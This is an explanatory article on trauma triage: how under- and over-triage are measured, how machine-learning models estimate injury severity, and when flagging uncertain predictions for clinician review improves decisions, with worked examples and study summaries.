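# Flagging uncertain injury-severity predictions in trauma triage and passing them to clinicians

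## Trauma triage and its two kinds of error

Trauma triage means sorting injured people by the likely severity of their injuries, so that patients in danger reach a hospital that can treat them and everyone else goes somewhere closer or less busy. Ambulance crews do most of this sorting at the scene, within minutes and without a scanner. Hospital staff do the rest when they decide which doctors should be ready when the patient arrives.

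The highest-level trauma centres have emergency physicians, anaesthetists and several kinds of surgeon immediately available. Newgard, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients*, cite an American study in which seriously injured adults treated in such centres had 20% lower in-hospital mortality than those treated in hospitals that were not trauma centres. But if a trauma centre also received every patient with a minor injury in its region, it would soon have no room for the seriously injured.

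Researchers have trained machine-learning models that use the information an emergency crew can record to estimate the probability that a patient has a severe injury. Some also estimate how reliable each prediction is, so that staff can pass uncertain cases to a clinician. Any such system has to improve on current human triage.

### One fall, three decisions

Suppose an 82-year-old woman trips in her kitchen and hits her head on the worktop. She takes an anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting) and a beta-blocker. Her daughter calls an ambulance. She is a typical patient for an English ambulance crew. In *The accuracy of prehospital triage decisions in English trauma networks*, Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2024) found that patients brought in by ambulance with more than trivial injuries had a median age of 73, and that 70% had fallen at ground level.

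The crew first has to judge how badly she is hurt. *Towards Intelligent Clinical Decision Support Systems for Prehospital Trauma Triage* (Bakidou, 2025) gives the usual order of examination: severe external bleeding, then airway, breathing, circulation, consciousness, and finally the exposed body. If her condition allows, the crew then takes her medical history and checks her from head to toe. By the end they have her pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen level, Glasgow Coma Scale score for consciousness (15 is fully alert), and the daughter's account of the fall.

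They compare all this with a triage tool, which is a checklist. The American guideline divides its criteria into high-risk and moderate-risk. High-risk criteria include being unable to follow commands, a suspected pelvic fracture, and a systolic blood pressure below 110 in patients aged 65 or over. Moderate-risk criteria include a high fall, a bad car crash, and a set of points that the guideline leaves to the crew's judgement. Two of those points fit the woman in the kitchen: a low fall with significant head impact at 65 or over, and anticoagulant use. Her blood pressure is 135, her pulse is 72 and she is talking, so she meets no high-risk criterion.

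The crew then also chooses the hospital. Under the American guideline, a high-risk patient should go to the highest-level trauma centre within reach, while a moderate-risk patient should preferably go to a trauma centre, of whatever level. English ambulance services each have their own tool, but the logic is similar. Abnormal vital signs or obvious major injuries oblige the crew to bypass nearer hospitals, while in most services the circumstances of the accident or the patient's age only prompt them to consider it. NICE, which issues clinical guidance for England, recommends that crews have immediate clinical advice from the ambulance control centre. It also tells them to divert to the nearest trauma unit, a less specialised hospital, if the patient needs a life-saving procedure that the crew cannot perform. These rules don't determine where the woman should go, so the crew has to use its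 judgement.

The last decision is whether a trauma team should meet her. If the crew is worried, it phones ahead with a "pre-alert" giving her age and sex, the time and mechanism of injury, suspected injuries, vital signs, treatment so far and expected arrival. Under the NICE guideline, a senior nurse or the trauma team leader takes the call and uses written local rules to set the size of the response. In Sweden and Norway, the crew's findings go to an emergency department nurse (Bakidou, Caragounis and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit*). Whoever decides has not yet seen the patient, so an underestimate at the scene carries over into the hospital. East of England Ambulance Service's *Re-issuing the silver trauma screening tool* warns that this can mean a longer wait for a CT scan and care from more junior staff.

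### Injury scores

To judge afterwards whether the crew was right, researchers need a definition of severe injury. The usual definition is based on the Injury Severity Score, which combines grades from the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Trained coders use this scale to grade each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (beyond treatment). They then take the worst grade in each of six body regions and add the squares of the three highest. The score runs from 1 to 75, and any grade 6 injury sets it to 75. The American College of Surgeons, whose Committee on Trauma sets standards for American trauma care, suggested defining severe injury as a score of 16 or more (*Evaluating and optimizing pre hospital trauma triage*, 2024).

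Suppose the woman has a small bleed over the surface of the brain (grade 3), a bruise within the brain (grade 3) and a broken wrist (grade 2). Both brain injuries lie in the head region, so only one of them counts:

Injury Severity Score = 3² + 2² = 13

The New Injury Severity Score drops the rule about regions and takes the three worst injuries wherever they are:

New Injury Severity Score = 3² + 3² + 2² = 22

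With the usual cut-off, she counts as severely injured only on the newer score. That score is never lower than the older one, and it is higher in patients like her, who have several injuries in one part of the body.

Nobody at the scene can work out a patient's injury-severity score. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* (Fuller, Baird and colleagues, 2026) describes how coders at the national trauma registry in England graded injuries from clinical records, imaging and post-mortem findings. The score can still be too low, because an early death can stop doctors from finding all the injuries. For that reason, *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026), an Ontario study, counted every patient who died within 24 hours as severely injured. One English ambulance service, SWAST, announced in *New Trauma Triage tool launch* (2025) that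 it would drop the word "Major" from the name of its triage tool because severity is often unclear early on.

### Counting the errors

Under-triage means sending a severely injured patient to a lower level of care than they need. Its rate is the share of severely injured patients whom crews and hospitals under-triage. Over-triage means sending a patient without severe injury to a trauma centre, or meeting that patient with a full trauma team. Its rate is harder to define because authors use different denominators.

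The table is a worked example with invented figures for 1,000 injured patients, sorted by the risk a model assigned to them.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Severely injured | Not severely injured | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 | 693 | 1% |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| 60% | 20 | 7 | 13 | 35% |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 960 | 4% |

If crews take everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more to the trauma centre, they take 100 patients, 23 of whom are severely injured. Sensitivity is the share of severely injured patients who are taken there, which is 23 of 40, or 57.5%. Under-triage is the remaining 42.5%. Specificity is the share of patients without severe injury who are not taken there, which is 883 of 960, or 92%. Over-triage is the remaining 8%. A surgeon at the trauma centre would instead calculate over-triage as the share of arriving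 patients who had no severe injury, which is 77 of 100, or 77%. Both figures are correct, and the literature calls both over-triage.

Lowering the cut-off to 5% raises sensitivity to 82.5% and reduces specificity to 72%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off for every possible cut-off, with sensitivity on one axis and 100% minus specificity on the other. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen severely injured patient has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without severe injury, with ties counting as half. The area is 0.82 here, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

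The area depends only on how the predictions rank the patients. Halving every prediction in the table would leave it at 0.82, even though the probabilities would then be wrong. Calibration measures whether the probabilities themselves are accurate, and can be checked by comparing the first column with the last. The model in the table is well calibrated up to 20%, but in the top group it predicts 60% where 35% of patients are severely injured. This overestimate makes no difference to a crew with a cut-off of 20%, but it would mislead anyone who took 60% as the actual risk.

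### How far practice falls short

The American College of Surgeons recommends under-triage of no more than 5% and over-triage of 25 to 35%, which in the table's terms means a sensitivity of at least 95% and a specificity of 65 to 75%. Newgard and colleagues cite a systematic review that found 14 to 34% under-triage and 12 to 31% over-triage across all ages. The results of the large recent studies look worse.

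The English study is the most direct test of what crews decide. Fuller and colleagues linked ambulance records from four regions to the national trauma registry, and counted a decision as positive when the crew took the patient to a major trauma centre and phoned ahead. They mainly used a definition of major trauma agreed by a panel of clinicians, which covered patients who would benefit from rapid care at such a centre; using an Injury Severity Score of 16 or more instead changed the results little. Sensitivity was 46.7% and specificity 94.5%. Among 1,000 patients like those studied, about 31 would have major trauma, and crews would identify 14 or 15 of them, along with about 53 patients who did not have it. Sensitivity ranged from 26% in the South West to 67% in London.

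When the researchers looked only at patients who needed an urgent intervention, such as emergency surgery or a large transfusion, sensitivity rose to 80% and specificity hardly changed. English crews are evidently much better at spotting patients who need immediate treatment than those whose scans later show serious injury.

In Norwegian data, the rates of under-triage and over-triage depend heavily on how they are defined. Bakidou and colleagues defined severe injury as a New Injury Severity Score above 15 and counted a severely injured patient as under-triaged if the ambulance went anywhere but one of the country's four trauma centres. This gave 56.0% under-triage and 30.6% over-triage. When they instead used the older Injury Severity Score and counted severely injured patients as under-triaged if no trauma team had met them, under-triage fell to 15.5%. Over-triage rose to 85.4%, but they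 now calculated it as a share of all patients whom a trauma team had met. The registry does not record where the accident happened, so some of the 56.0% may have been hurt far from all four centres.

In Ontario, Tillmann and colleagues followed 281,268 injured adults over 11 years and found 63.5% under-triage and 12.3% over-triage. Surgeons measure over-triage as the share of patients brought directly to a trauma centre who had only minor injuries, which was 52.9%. New triage rules in 2015 coincided with a 15% relative drop in under-triage, but the rate then rose by 2.4% a year. The researchers suspect that crews returned to old habits after their training. They had no paramedic records to confirm this and could not tell which patients had come by ambulance.

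In 2026 Fuller and colleagues applied 22 triage tools by computer to English ambulance records, and none met the American targets. The most sensitive of their own new tools had 72% sensitivity and 76% specificity.

The targets may not make sense everywhere. At the English rate of 31 major trauma patients in 1,000, a tool with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity would send about 320 people to the trauma centre, and roughly 290 of them would not need it. Fuller and colleagues point to several economic evaluations that favour high specificity for this reason. The American panel prioritises avoiding missed injuries, because under-triage is associated with higher mortality. The disagreement is over how many unnecessary journeys to accept in order to avoid missing one patient, which cannot be decided from accuracy figures.

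Crews also do better than their own checklists. Among the same 2,757 patients in the 2024 study, the mandatory steps of the West Midlands tool would have had a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 88%. The crews' actual decisions had the same sensitivity but a specificity of 94.5%. However, the crews could see the patients, while the computer applied the tool using only their records.

### Why crews miss older patients

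Sensitivity in the English study fell from 80.6% in children under 16 to 22.7% in people over 90, partly for physiological reasons. A systolic blood pressure below 90 is a standard warning sign, but Newgard and colleagues report that it identifies only 4 to 5% of seriously injured older adults. Raising the threshold to 110 identifies 13 to 29%. A normal pulse, such as the woman's 72, is also weak evidence that a patient is well, because patients on beta-blockers may not develop a fast pulse even in shock, according to NHS Scotland's *Silver trauma*. Cognitive decline makes a head injury harder to assess, and bleeding may not show until days after the crew has left, according to *Challenges of prehospital silver trauma patients*.

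A low fall also looks harmless, which matters because crews notice the mechanism of injury first and base most of their decisions on it, as the American College of Surgeons (2022) observed when presenting the new guideline. Yet 35% of the English patients with major trauma had fallen less than a metre.

Sending every older person who falls to a trauma centre would catch these patients but overwhelm the centre. Low falls are so common that they do little to identify serious injury. Newgard and colleagues give a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to 1.9, which means that such a fall multiplies the odds of serious injury by less than two and would raise a 3% risk to 6% at most. Harthi, Goodacre and Sampson (2025) report in *Optimising prehospital trauma triage for older adults* that when Ohio adopted special criteria for older patients, sensitivity in that group rose from 61% to 93% and specificity fell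 from 61% to 49%. The trade-off looks even worse in England, where adding the discretionary step of the London tool, which covers special circumstances, would raise sensitivity from 57% to 87% and cut specificity from 85% to 29%.

Harthi and colleagues also list gaps in paramedic training and bias about age among the causes. However, some cases counted as misses may be deliberate choices. At any age, fewer than 1% of the English patients who went without a pre-alert to a trauma centre needed an urgent intervention, and Fuller and colleagues suggest that crews may be choosing the patients they think will benefit most. Some studies found lower mortality among older people treated at trauma centres, and others found no effect. The American panel recommends that seriously injured older adults go to trauma centres until the evidence is clearer.

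## State how flagging is supposed to make triage safer

Any model that estimates the risk of severe injury will be wrong about some patients. Flagging is meant to identify the predictions most likely to be wrong before anyone acts on them. The system passes patients with flagged predictions to a clinician, the reviewer, who makes the decision. Crews use the other predictions as usual.

This makes triage safer only if four things are true:

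1. The flags pick out the patients the model gets wrong.
2. Reviewers do better than the model on those patients.
3. The review comes in time to affect the decision.
4. Crews handle unflagged predictions no worse than they would in a system without flags.

Researchers can test each of these separately, and if any one fails, the whole system may do no good.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 170 of 1,000 injured patients are severely injured, a much higher share than in the English data. The model misses 17 of the 170, which is 10% under-triage. That rate is ambitious but not unrealistic. *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model*, a Dutch study, found 29.6% under-triage in the patients used to test its model, and calculated that the model could cut this to 14.8% at 35% over-triage, or to 8.7% at 50%.

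The system flags 200 patients:

| | Patients | Severely injured | Model would miss | Model's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Not flagged | 800 | 110 | 5 | 4.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 170 | 17 | 10% |

When reviewers take over the flagged patients, their misses replace the model's 12. The 5 misses among unflagged patients remain:

Total misses = 5 + 60 × reviewers' miss rate on flagged, severely injured patients

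If reviewers miss 15% of the 60 patients, they miss 9, which brings the total to 14, three fewer than with the model alone. If they miss 30%, they miss 18, and the total rises to 23. Flagging lowers the total only if reviewers miss less than 20%, the model's own miss rate on the same patients.

A reviewer's average accuracy can be a very misleading guide to whether giving them the flagged patients will reduce misses. Suppose a reviewer would miss 9 of the 60 flagged patients and 20 of the other 110. That is 29 misses in all, compared with the model's 17, yet giving this reviewer the flagged patients and leaving the rest to the model cuts the total to 14. Another reviewer would miss 15 of the 60 flagged patients but only 1 of the other 110. That is 16 misses, one fewer than the model, but giving this reviewer the flagged patients raises the total to 20.

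The same rule applies to overall accuracy. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study from environmental AI, explains that handing over a group of cases raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that group. The change is the reviewer's accuracy on the group minus the model's, multiplied by the share of cases handed over.

Counting only misses would also make some bad reviewers look perfect. A reviewer who sent all 200 flagged patients to the trauma centre would miss no severe injuries among them, and the total would fall to 5. But 140 of those patients have no severe injury, and sending everyone doesn't require a clinician.

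### Whether flags find the misses

Researchers can check the flags by running a model on patients whose correct classification they already know and seeing whether it was less confident when it was wrong. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for a model that sorts general emergency patients into five levels of urgency, using two hospital datasets, one of which covers 418,100 visits. A randomly chosen wrong prediction had a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen right one about 81% of the time in one dataset and 79% in the other.

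In the larger test, the model assigned too low an urgency level to 9.6% of all patients, but to only 4.7% of the 80% with the highest confidence scores. The flagged fifth therefore contained about three in five of the under-triaged patients, a somewhat smaller share than the 12 out of 17 in the example. No clinician reviewed the flagged patients, so the 4.7% applies only to the patients left to the model, not the whole system.

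A flag can also do well on this kind of test by catching false alarms while missing severely injured patients whom the model confidently rates as low-risk. *CURA* (2026), a study of models that predict risk from clinical text, measures how often models confidently class high-risk patients as safe, and how many events they miss per 1,000 patients left to them. In the example, the second figure is 5 in 800, or about 6 per 1,000. That figure is probably more useful for a trauma system, because nobody will recheck those patients.

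### Late reviews and unflagged patients

A review is no use if it arrives after the crew has chosen a hospital. Suppose a third of the reviews in the example come too late, and crews follow the model in those cases. The model misses 4 of the 20 severely injured patients affected, and the careful reviewers miss 6 of the other 40. Total misses rise from 14 to 15, so most of the benefit remains. Waiting at the scene for an answer could be worse, because it would delay all 200 flagged patients, including the 60 with severe injuries, who most need to get to hospital.

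Flagging can also affect how crews treat unflagged patients, which is easier to overlook. The example assumes that crews always follow the model when there is no flag, but real crews sometimes overrule it. Suppose that without flags, crews would catch three of the five patients the model missed in the unflagged group and none of the other 12 it missed, leaving 14 misses. If crews take the absence of a flag as reassurance and stop catching those three, the system with flags also has 14 misses, so the reviewers' work has not reduced the total.

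This is a realistic worry. In *Human–AI collaboration for prehospital trauma triage*, Bakidou, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2025) quote a participant in a Swedish design workshop who said they would stop thinking about the question once the model agreed with them.

### Patients who are hard for everyone

Patients who are hard for a model to classify may be hard for clinicians to assess too. The 82-year-old woman who fell in her kitchen is a difficult case because her pulse and blood pressure are normal, and a doctor on the phone will be given the same readings.

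The best evidence on flagging uncertain predictions comes from chest X-rays. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) compared nine physicians with a model at spotting signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, on 414 images. Overall, the model was right 84.7% of the time and the physicians 80.8%. On the 20.8% of images where the model was uncertain, the physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the model 59.6%. When the model read every image first and passed the uncertain ones to a physician, accuracy was 86.9%, higher than either achieved alone.

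The physicians also found those images hard and got three in ten of them wrong, but the model did worse. The physicians and the model were both uncertain about the same image only 1.7% of the time. On images where the physicians disagreed with each other, their lead shrank to 70.2% against the model's 67.8%.

This is encouraging, but the confidence intervals for the two accuracies on uncertain images overlap. The study also used the other physicians' combined opinion as the correct answer, so any mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct. Trauma researchers have a better standard in the injury scores.

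Ambulance staff want help with these patients. When the Swedish workshop discussed an older person who had fallen at home, a participant suggested that AI might be needed most for people "on the borderline". But the participant meant help from the model. If the system flags borderline patients instead, the crew gets no usable answer from the model and has to rely on the reviewer.

Reviewers may perform worse with a flag than without one. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians working on written cases of respiratory failure missed 31% of the treatments patients needed when there was no AI, and 42% when they saw a message that the model was deferring to them. The same 11-point rise would take the careful reviewers in the example from 15% to 26%, well past break-even.

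### When review cannot change the decision

A reviewer can know more than the model without changing the decision. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives the woman in the kitchen a 20% risk of severe injury. Whether she is severely injured is uncertain, but the right decision may already be clear, because missing a severe injury is worse than making an unnecessary journey.

Suppose a miss is five times as bad as an unnecessary journey. Taking her to the local hospital then has an expected harm of 0.2 × 5 = 1, measured in unnecessary journeys. Taking her to the trauma centre has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the crew should go there. The two harms are equal at a risk of one in six, or about 17%. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) gives the general rule for this cut-off, which is the harm of a false alarm divided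 by the sum of the harms of a false alarm and a miss.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) proved in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of consulting someone is the expected gain from changing the action after hearing their opinion. Consulting them therefore has no value if nothing they might say would move the risk across the cut-off.

A reviewer who sees only the ambulance record might raise the woman's risk to 23% or lower it to 17%, with equal probability. Both are above one in six, so the crew drives to the trauma centre either way. A reviewer who also talks to the daughter learns much more, and might raise the risk to 35% or lower it to 5%, again with equal probability. At 5%, the expected loss is 0.25 for the local hospital and 0.95 for the trauma centre, so switching to the local hospital reduces it by 0.70. This happens half the time, so the conversation is worth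 0.35 of an unnecessary journey, before subtracting the reviewer's time.

Review can reduce under-triage only among patients the model places below the cut-off. If the model already puts a patient above it, the only change a reviewer can make is to send them somewhere less specialised, which can save an unnecessary journey or create a new miss but can't prevent a miss. In the worked example, the model places 48 of the 60 flagged patients with severe injuries above the cut-off and would miss the other 12. If reviewers correct 8 of those 12 misses and wrongly turn away 5 of the 48, 9 misses remain, which is the good result. If they correct the same 8 but turn away 14 of the 48, there are 18 misses, which is the bad result.

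Shah and colleagues also tested their idea on 500 chest X-rays, using a model and five radiologists. When misses and false alarms counted equally, the images on which a radiologist improved the prediction most tended to be those where asking one was most useful, with an average correlation of 0.48. When a miss counted five times as much as a false alarm, the correlation was −0.05. With that same weighting and enough time to review a fifth of the images, choosing those nearest the one-in-six cut-off gained about a quarter more than choosing those where the model was least sure of the diagnosis. These gains assume that someone uses a statistical formula to combine the radiologist's reading with the model's prediction, which ambulance crews won't do.

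The objection is strongest when the reviewer has only the data that the model had. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a calibrated probability is then all anyone needs to choose the best action. They add that people given the same data as a statistical model usually do worse than the model. The objection is weaker if the reviewer has information that the model lacks. For example, the daughter may mention that her mother has been repeating herself since the fall. Among women with the same recorded data who are also repeating themselves, the risk may be far from 20%, and a crew that relied on the model's figure could make a worse decision.

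Reviewers can also contribute judgement. The calculation above uses a fixed five-to-one ratio and only two destinations, but a reviewer may know that the trauma centre is an hour away, that the woman has refused surgery, or that the local hospital could scan her and transfer her if needed. The proof by Shah and colleagues assumes that the available actions and their penalties are fixed, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who changes either.

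### Two reasons for uncertainty

The reason a prediction is uncertain affects what a reviewer can add. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that even the best possible model could not predict from the available data. For example, among 82-year-old women with the same fall and vital signs, some have a brain bleed and others don't, and training on more patients won't help tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in the model or its training data, such as having very few similar patients to train on, and more data or a better model can reduce it.

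A predicted risk of 30% already includes the aleatoric uncertainty, because about 30 in 100 such patients will have the outcome and nobody knows which 30. The epistemic uncertainty appears as a range around the 30%. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two models of death after a heart attack, one built with data from 40,830 patients and the other with data from 500. The model built with 500 patients gave one patient a risk of 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. Patients with unusual combinations of characteristics will have less certain estimates, because the training data contain few people like them.

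Suppose the model gives two patients a 20% risk each. The woman in the kitchen resembles thousands of patients in the training data, and her interval runs from 18% to 22%. The other is a young man with a rare bone disease, and his interval runs from 3% to 55%. A doctor who rereads the woman's recorded vital signs will probably learn nothing new, so repeating the measurements, questioning the daughter or getting a scan would be more useful. For the man, a doctor who has treated people with his disease might estimate the risk better than the model from the same record.

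If there is no time for any of this, Riley and colleagues would still decide by the single best estimate, which sends both patients to the trauma centre under the five-to-one ratio. They suggest that an interval that extends well to either side of the cut-off, like the man's, may be a reason to look for more information.

A real system can't reliably distinguish these two situations. De Jong and colleagues report that estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty tend to rise and fall together, and that current methods fail to detect epistemic uncertainty when aleatoric uncertainty is high. They conclude that it isn't yet feasible to assign a different action to each kind. A reviewer who receives a flag therefore has to consider both possibilities, and needs the patient's record and a way to ask the crew for information missing from it.

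## Choose the outcome and build the severity classifier

A system that flags uncertain predictions needs a severity classifier, a model that estimates the probability of severe injury from early patient data. Developers train it on past patients with known outcomes, so they first have to choose which outcome it will predict. Crews need to know whether a patient would do better at a trauma centre, but no registry records that. Developers use injury scores or treatment records instead, and each misses some patients who would do better at a trauma centre.

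### What the model should predict

Models from Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States all predict whether a patient's injury score is above 15. Coders can grade injuries on the same scale at any hospital, so the scores are easy to compare. But the score measures damage to the body, not the need for treatment. A patient with a single grade 3 injury scores only 9, even if surgeons have to operate at once to stop the bleeding.

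For this reason Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Performance of the National Field Triage Guidelines Using Machine Learning*, gave their American model a second outcome, early use of critical resources. A patient meets it if any of these happens within 24 hours of arrival: intubation, admission to intensive care straight from the emergency department, surgery to stop bleeding, an image-guided procedure, brain monitoring, or death in hospital. In their test data, 28% of patients met this definition, while 17% had an Injury Severity Score of 16 or more. About 21% went to intensive care and only 2.4% had surgery to stop bleeding, so a model trained on this outcome mostly learns to predict intensive care admission, which probably depends on each hospital's habits as well as on the injuries.

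*Prehospital triage of trauma patients* (2025) describes a Danish model that predicts major surgery within 12 hours of arrival. This outcome is close to the care that a trauma centre can offer and a smaller hospital may not. However, it leaves out patients who need intensive care but no operation, and those who die before surgeons can operate. It also combines types of surgery that are not equally predictable, with an area under the curve of 0.90–0.95 for neurosurgery but 0.69–0.88 for vascular surgery.

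Predicting transfusion identifies patients who are bleeding heavily and gives the hospital time to prepare blood. AABB's *AI Model May Help Identify Trauma Patients Requiring Prehospital Transfusion* (2026), a news item from an association for transfusion medicine, summarises a study of such models in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The news item cautions that the transfusions in trauma registries reflect clinicians' judgement and local practice. A patient who needed blood but received none therefore counts as not needing it. Many patients with serious brain injuries never need a transfusion.

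A narrower option is to predict what the crew will have to do next. *A Machine Learning Trauma Triage Model for Critical Care Transport* (Weidman, Malakouti and colleagues, 2025) used continuous monitor readings from 2,809 patients to predict life-saving interventions, such as securing the airway or giving blood, in two-minute periods. This could help during the journey, but a patient who needs no such intervention on the way may still need a trauma centre.

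The 82-year-old woman who fell in her kitchen would be a positive case for some of these models and a negative one for others. She is severely injured on the New Injury Severity Score but not on the older Injury Severity Score. She counts as using critical resources if the hospital admits her to intensive care, and as a surgical case only if a neurosurgeon operates. She is unlikely to need a transfusion.

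Outcomes based on treatment also reflect doctors' past decisions. If doctors have been less willing to operate on older people or admit them to intensive care, a model trained on those decisions will predict lower risks for older people than for younger people with the same injuries. Injury scores are less affected, although coders can grade only the injuries that doctors found. An injury score is probably the best main outcome for a system meant to catch the older patients whom crews miss, but developers should also report results for critical resources.

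### How boosted trees turn data into a risk

The Swedish, Dutch and American models all use gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the patient, such as whether she is over 75 and then whether the crew suspects a head injury. Each route through the questions ends in a number that raises or lowers the predicted risk. Training goes as follows:

1. The software gives every patient the same starting risk.
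2. It compares the predictions with the real outcomes and builds a tree that reduces the errors.
3. It adds a fraction of that tree's numbers to the predictions.
4. It builds another tree to reduce the errors that remain, and repeats the process.

The American model goes through up to 1,051 rounds and adds about 4% of each tree's correction.

The numbers add up on a scale of log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk. In an invented example with only three trees, the starting risk is 3%, or −3.48 in log-odds. The trees add 0.9 for a suspected head injury and 0.5 for a fall at the woman's age, and subtract 0.1 because she is fully conscious:

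−3.48 + 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.1 = −2.18

Converting this back gives a risk of about 10%.

Each question in a tree can depend on the previous answer, so a tree can treat a blood pressure of 105 differently in a 25-year-old and an 82-year-old. During training, the software also learns which branch to follow when a value is missing, so the Dutch model can give a prediction before anyone has measured the patient's blood pressure. Logistic regression, the older method, adds up one weighted term for each input and needs a value for every input.

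Boosted trees may be only slightly more accurate than logistic regression. In *On Scene Injury Severity Prediction (OSISP) model for trauma*, Bakidou, Caragounis and colleagues (2023) tried five kinds of model on the same Swedish patients. Boosted trees reached an area under the curve of 0.87–0.88, depending on how the researchers handled missing data, and logistic regression reached 0.86–0.87. They suggested that logistic regression might be the better choice for a clinical test, because its weights help explain each prediction.

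With either method, the output is a single probability, with nothing to indicate how far a crew can trust it.

### Tests on new patients

| Model | Outcome | Patients used to build it | Patients used to test it | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSISP | New Injury Severity Score above 15 | 47,357 in Sweden | 29,709 in Norway | 0.83 |
| Dutch TraumaTriage App | Injury Severity Score of 16 or more | 51,001 in Brabant | 29,737 in Utrecht | 0.85 |
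| American | Injury Severity Score of 16 or more | 672,309 from 2017–2018 | 508,703 from 2019 | 0.75 |
| Danish | Major surgery within 12 hours | About 4,100 | About 460 from the same dataset | 0.80–0.86 |
| Transfusion | Any transfusion | 364,350 in the United States | 54,210 in five other countries | About 0.87 |

These areas cannbe used to rank the models because the outcomes and patients differ. For example, more than 90% of the American patients came from higher-level trauma centres, so crews had already removed many of the easy cases. In *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field and found areas from 0.75 to 0.93 for prehospital triage. They argue that researchers should focus on sensitivity at clinical thresholds fixed in advance.

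The Dutch model has the most realistic test. *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model* covers adults whom two ambulance services took to trauma centres of any level. Of the test patients, 3.1% were severely injured, the same share as in England. The model's 12 inputs are age, blood pressure, oxygen level, consciousness, the type of accident, the dispatch priority, and six items on where the crew suspected serious injury. Research assistants took the suspected injuries from the crews' notes, so the model relied on what crews believed at the scene.

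Those beliefs, or the way crews recorded them, varied widely between regions. Crews suspected a serious limb injury in 43% of patients in Utrecht and 22% in Brabant, although the median injury score was 9 in both regions. In the app, crews will enter their suspicions directly, which could change the results again.

The reduction in under-triage from 29.6% to 14.8% also looks less impressive once over-triage is considered. Crews in Utrecht had over-triage of 13.4%, whereas the model's 14.8% assumes over-triage of 35%. The model would find about 136 more severely injured patients but send roughly 6,200 more people without severe injuries to a higher-level centre, which is about 46 unnecessary journeys for each extra patient found. If a miss is only five times as bad as an unnecessary journey, the harm from the extra journeys outweighs the benefit. A fairer comparison would hold the model's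 over-triage at the crews' 13.4%.

The American result needs more care. Chen and colleagues report under-triage of about 8%, but they divide the missed patients by everyone the model classes as not severely injured. Among 1,000 patients like those in their 2019 data, 171 would be severely injured. With specificity fixed at 50%, the model would miss 35 of them and class 450 patients in all as not severely injured:

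- As a share of severely injured patients, under-triage is 35 in 171, or 20.6%.
- As a share of patients classed as not severely injured, it is 35 in 450, or 7.8%.

The smaller figure falls further when severe injuries are rarer. The researchers calculate that it would be 1.3% if only 3% of patients were severely injured, but the model would still miss a fifth of those patients. The model also ranked patients aged 60 or over less well, with an area under the curve of 0.71, and crews already miss severe injuries most often in older patients.

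Chen and colleagues found that the high-risk criteria in the 2011 American guideline had a sensitivity of only 61.6% at the same 50% specificity. However, only 12% of the patients met any of those criteria. To reach 50% specificity with the checklist, crews would have to take many patients who met none of the criteria to a trauma center. No crew would do that, so the comparison overstates the model's advantage.

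The Danish researchers used neural networks, another kind of machine-learning model, with repeated vital signs from the first 5, 10 and 20 minutes of care. Their test set was a tenth of the original 4,578 patients, so few patients in it can have needed any one type of surgery. The test also doesn't measure how the model would perform outside the Danish data.

The transfusion models had a harder test. According to *Researchers validate AI tool that can predict which trauma patients need blood*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the same study, the researchers built them with American data and tested them on patients in Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Ireland and Canada. Most of the 25 earlier bleeding and transfusion models discussed in *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* had no such external test. AABB adds that patients with a high predicted probability were also more likely to need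 early surgery for bleeding or to die from it. This suggests that the predictions reflect bleeding itself as well as doctors' habits.

### OSISP's inputs

OSISP had an area under the curve of 0.88 in Sweden and 0.83 in Norway. This drop matters in practice because, at 5% under-triage, over-triage was 43–46% in the Swedish data and 61% in the Norwegian.

Both results are probably better than a crew could achieve, because nine of the 21 inputs came from hospital coding. These nine inputs show whether the patient had an injury to the head, face, neck, chest, abdomen, spine, arms, legs or body surface. If a scan finds a ruptured spleen in a man with no visible injuries, coders record an abdominal injury, and OSISP uses that record to predict how severe his injuries are, although the crew could not have known about the spleen.

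When Bakidou and colleagues removed these nine inputs from the Swedish models, the area fell from 0.80–0.89 to 0.57–0.74. Crews can record suspected injuries, and triage forms in some Swedish regions already have a place for them. But crews will overlook some injuries and suspect others that aren't there, so performance in an ambulance may lie between the two ranges. Neither the Swedish nor the Norwegian study tested the model with injury locations that crews had entered.

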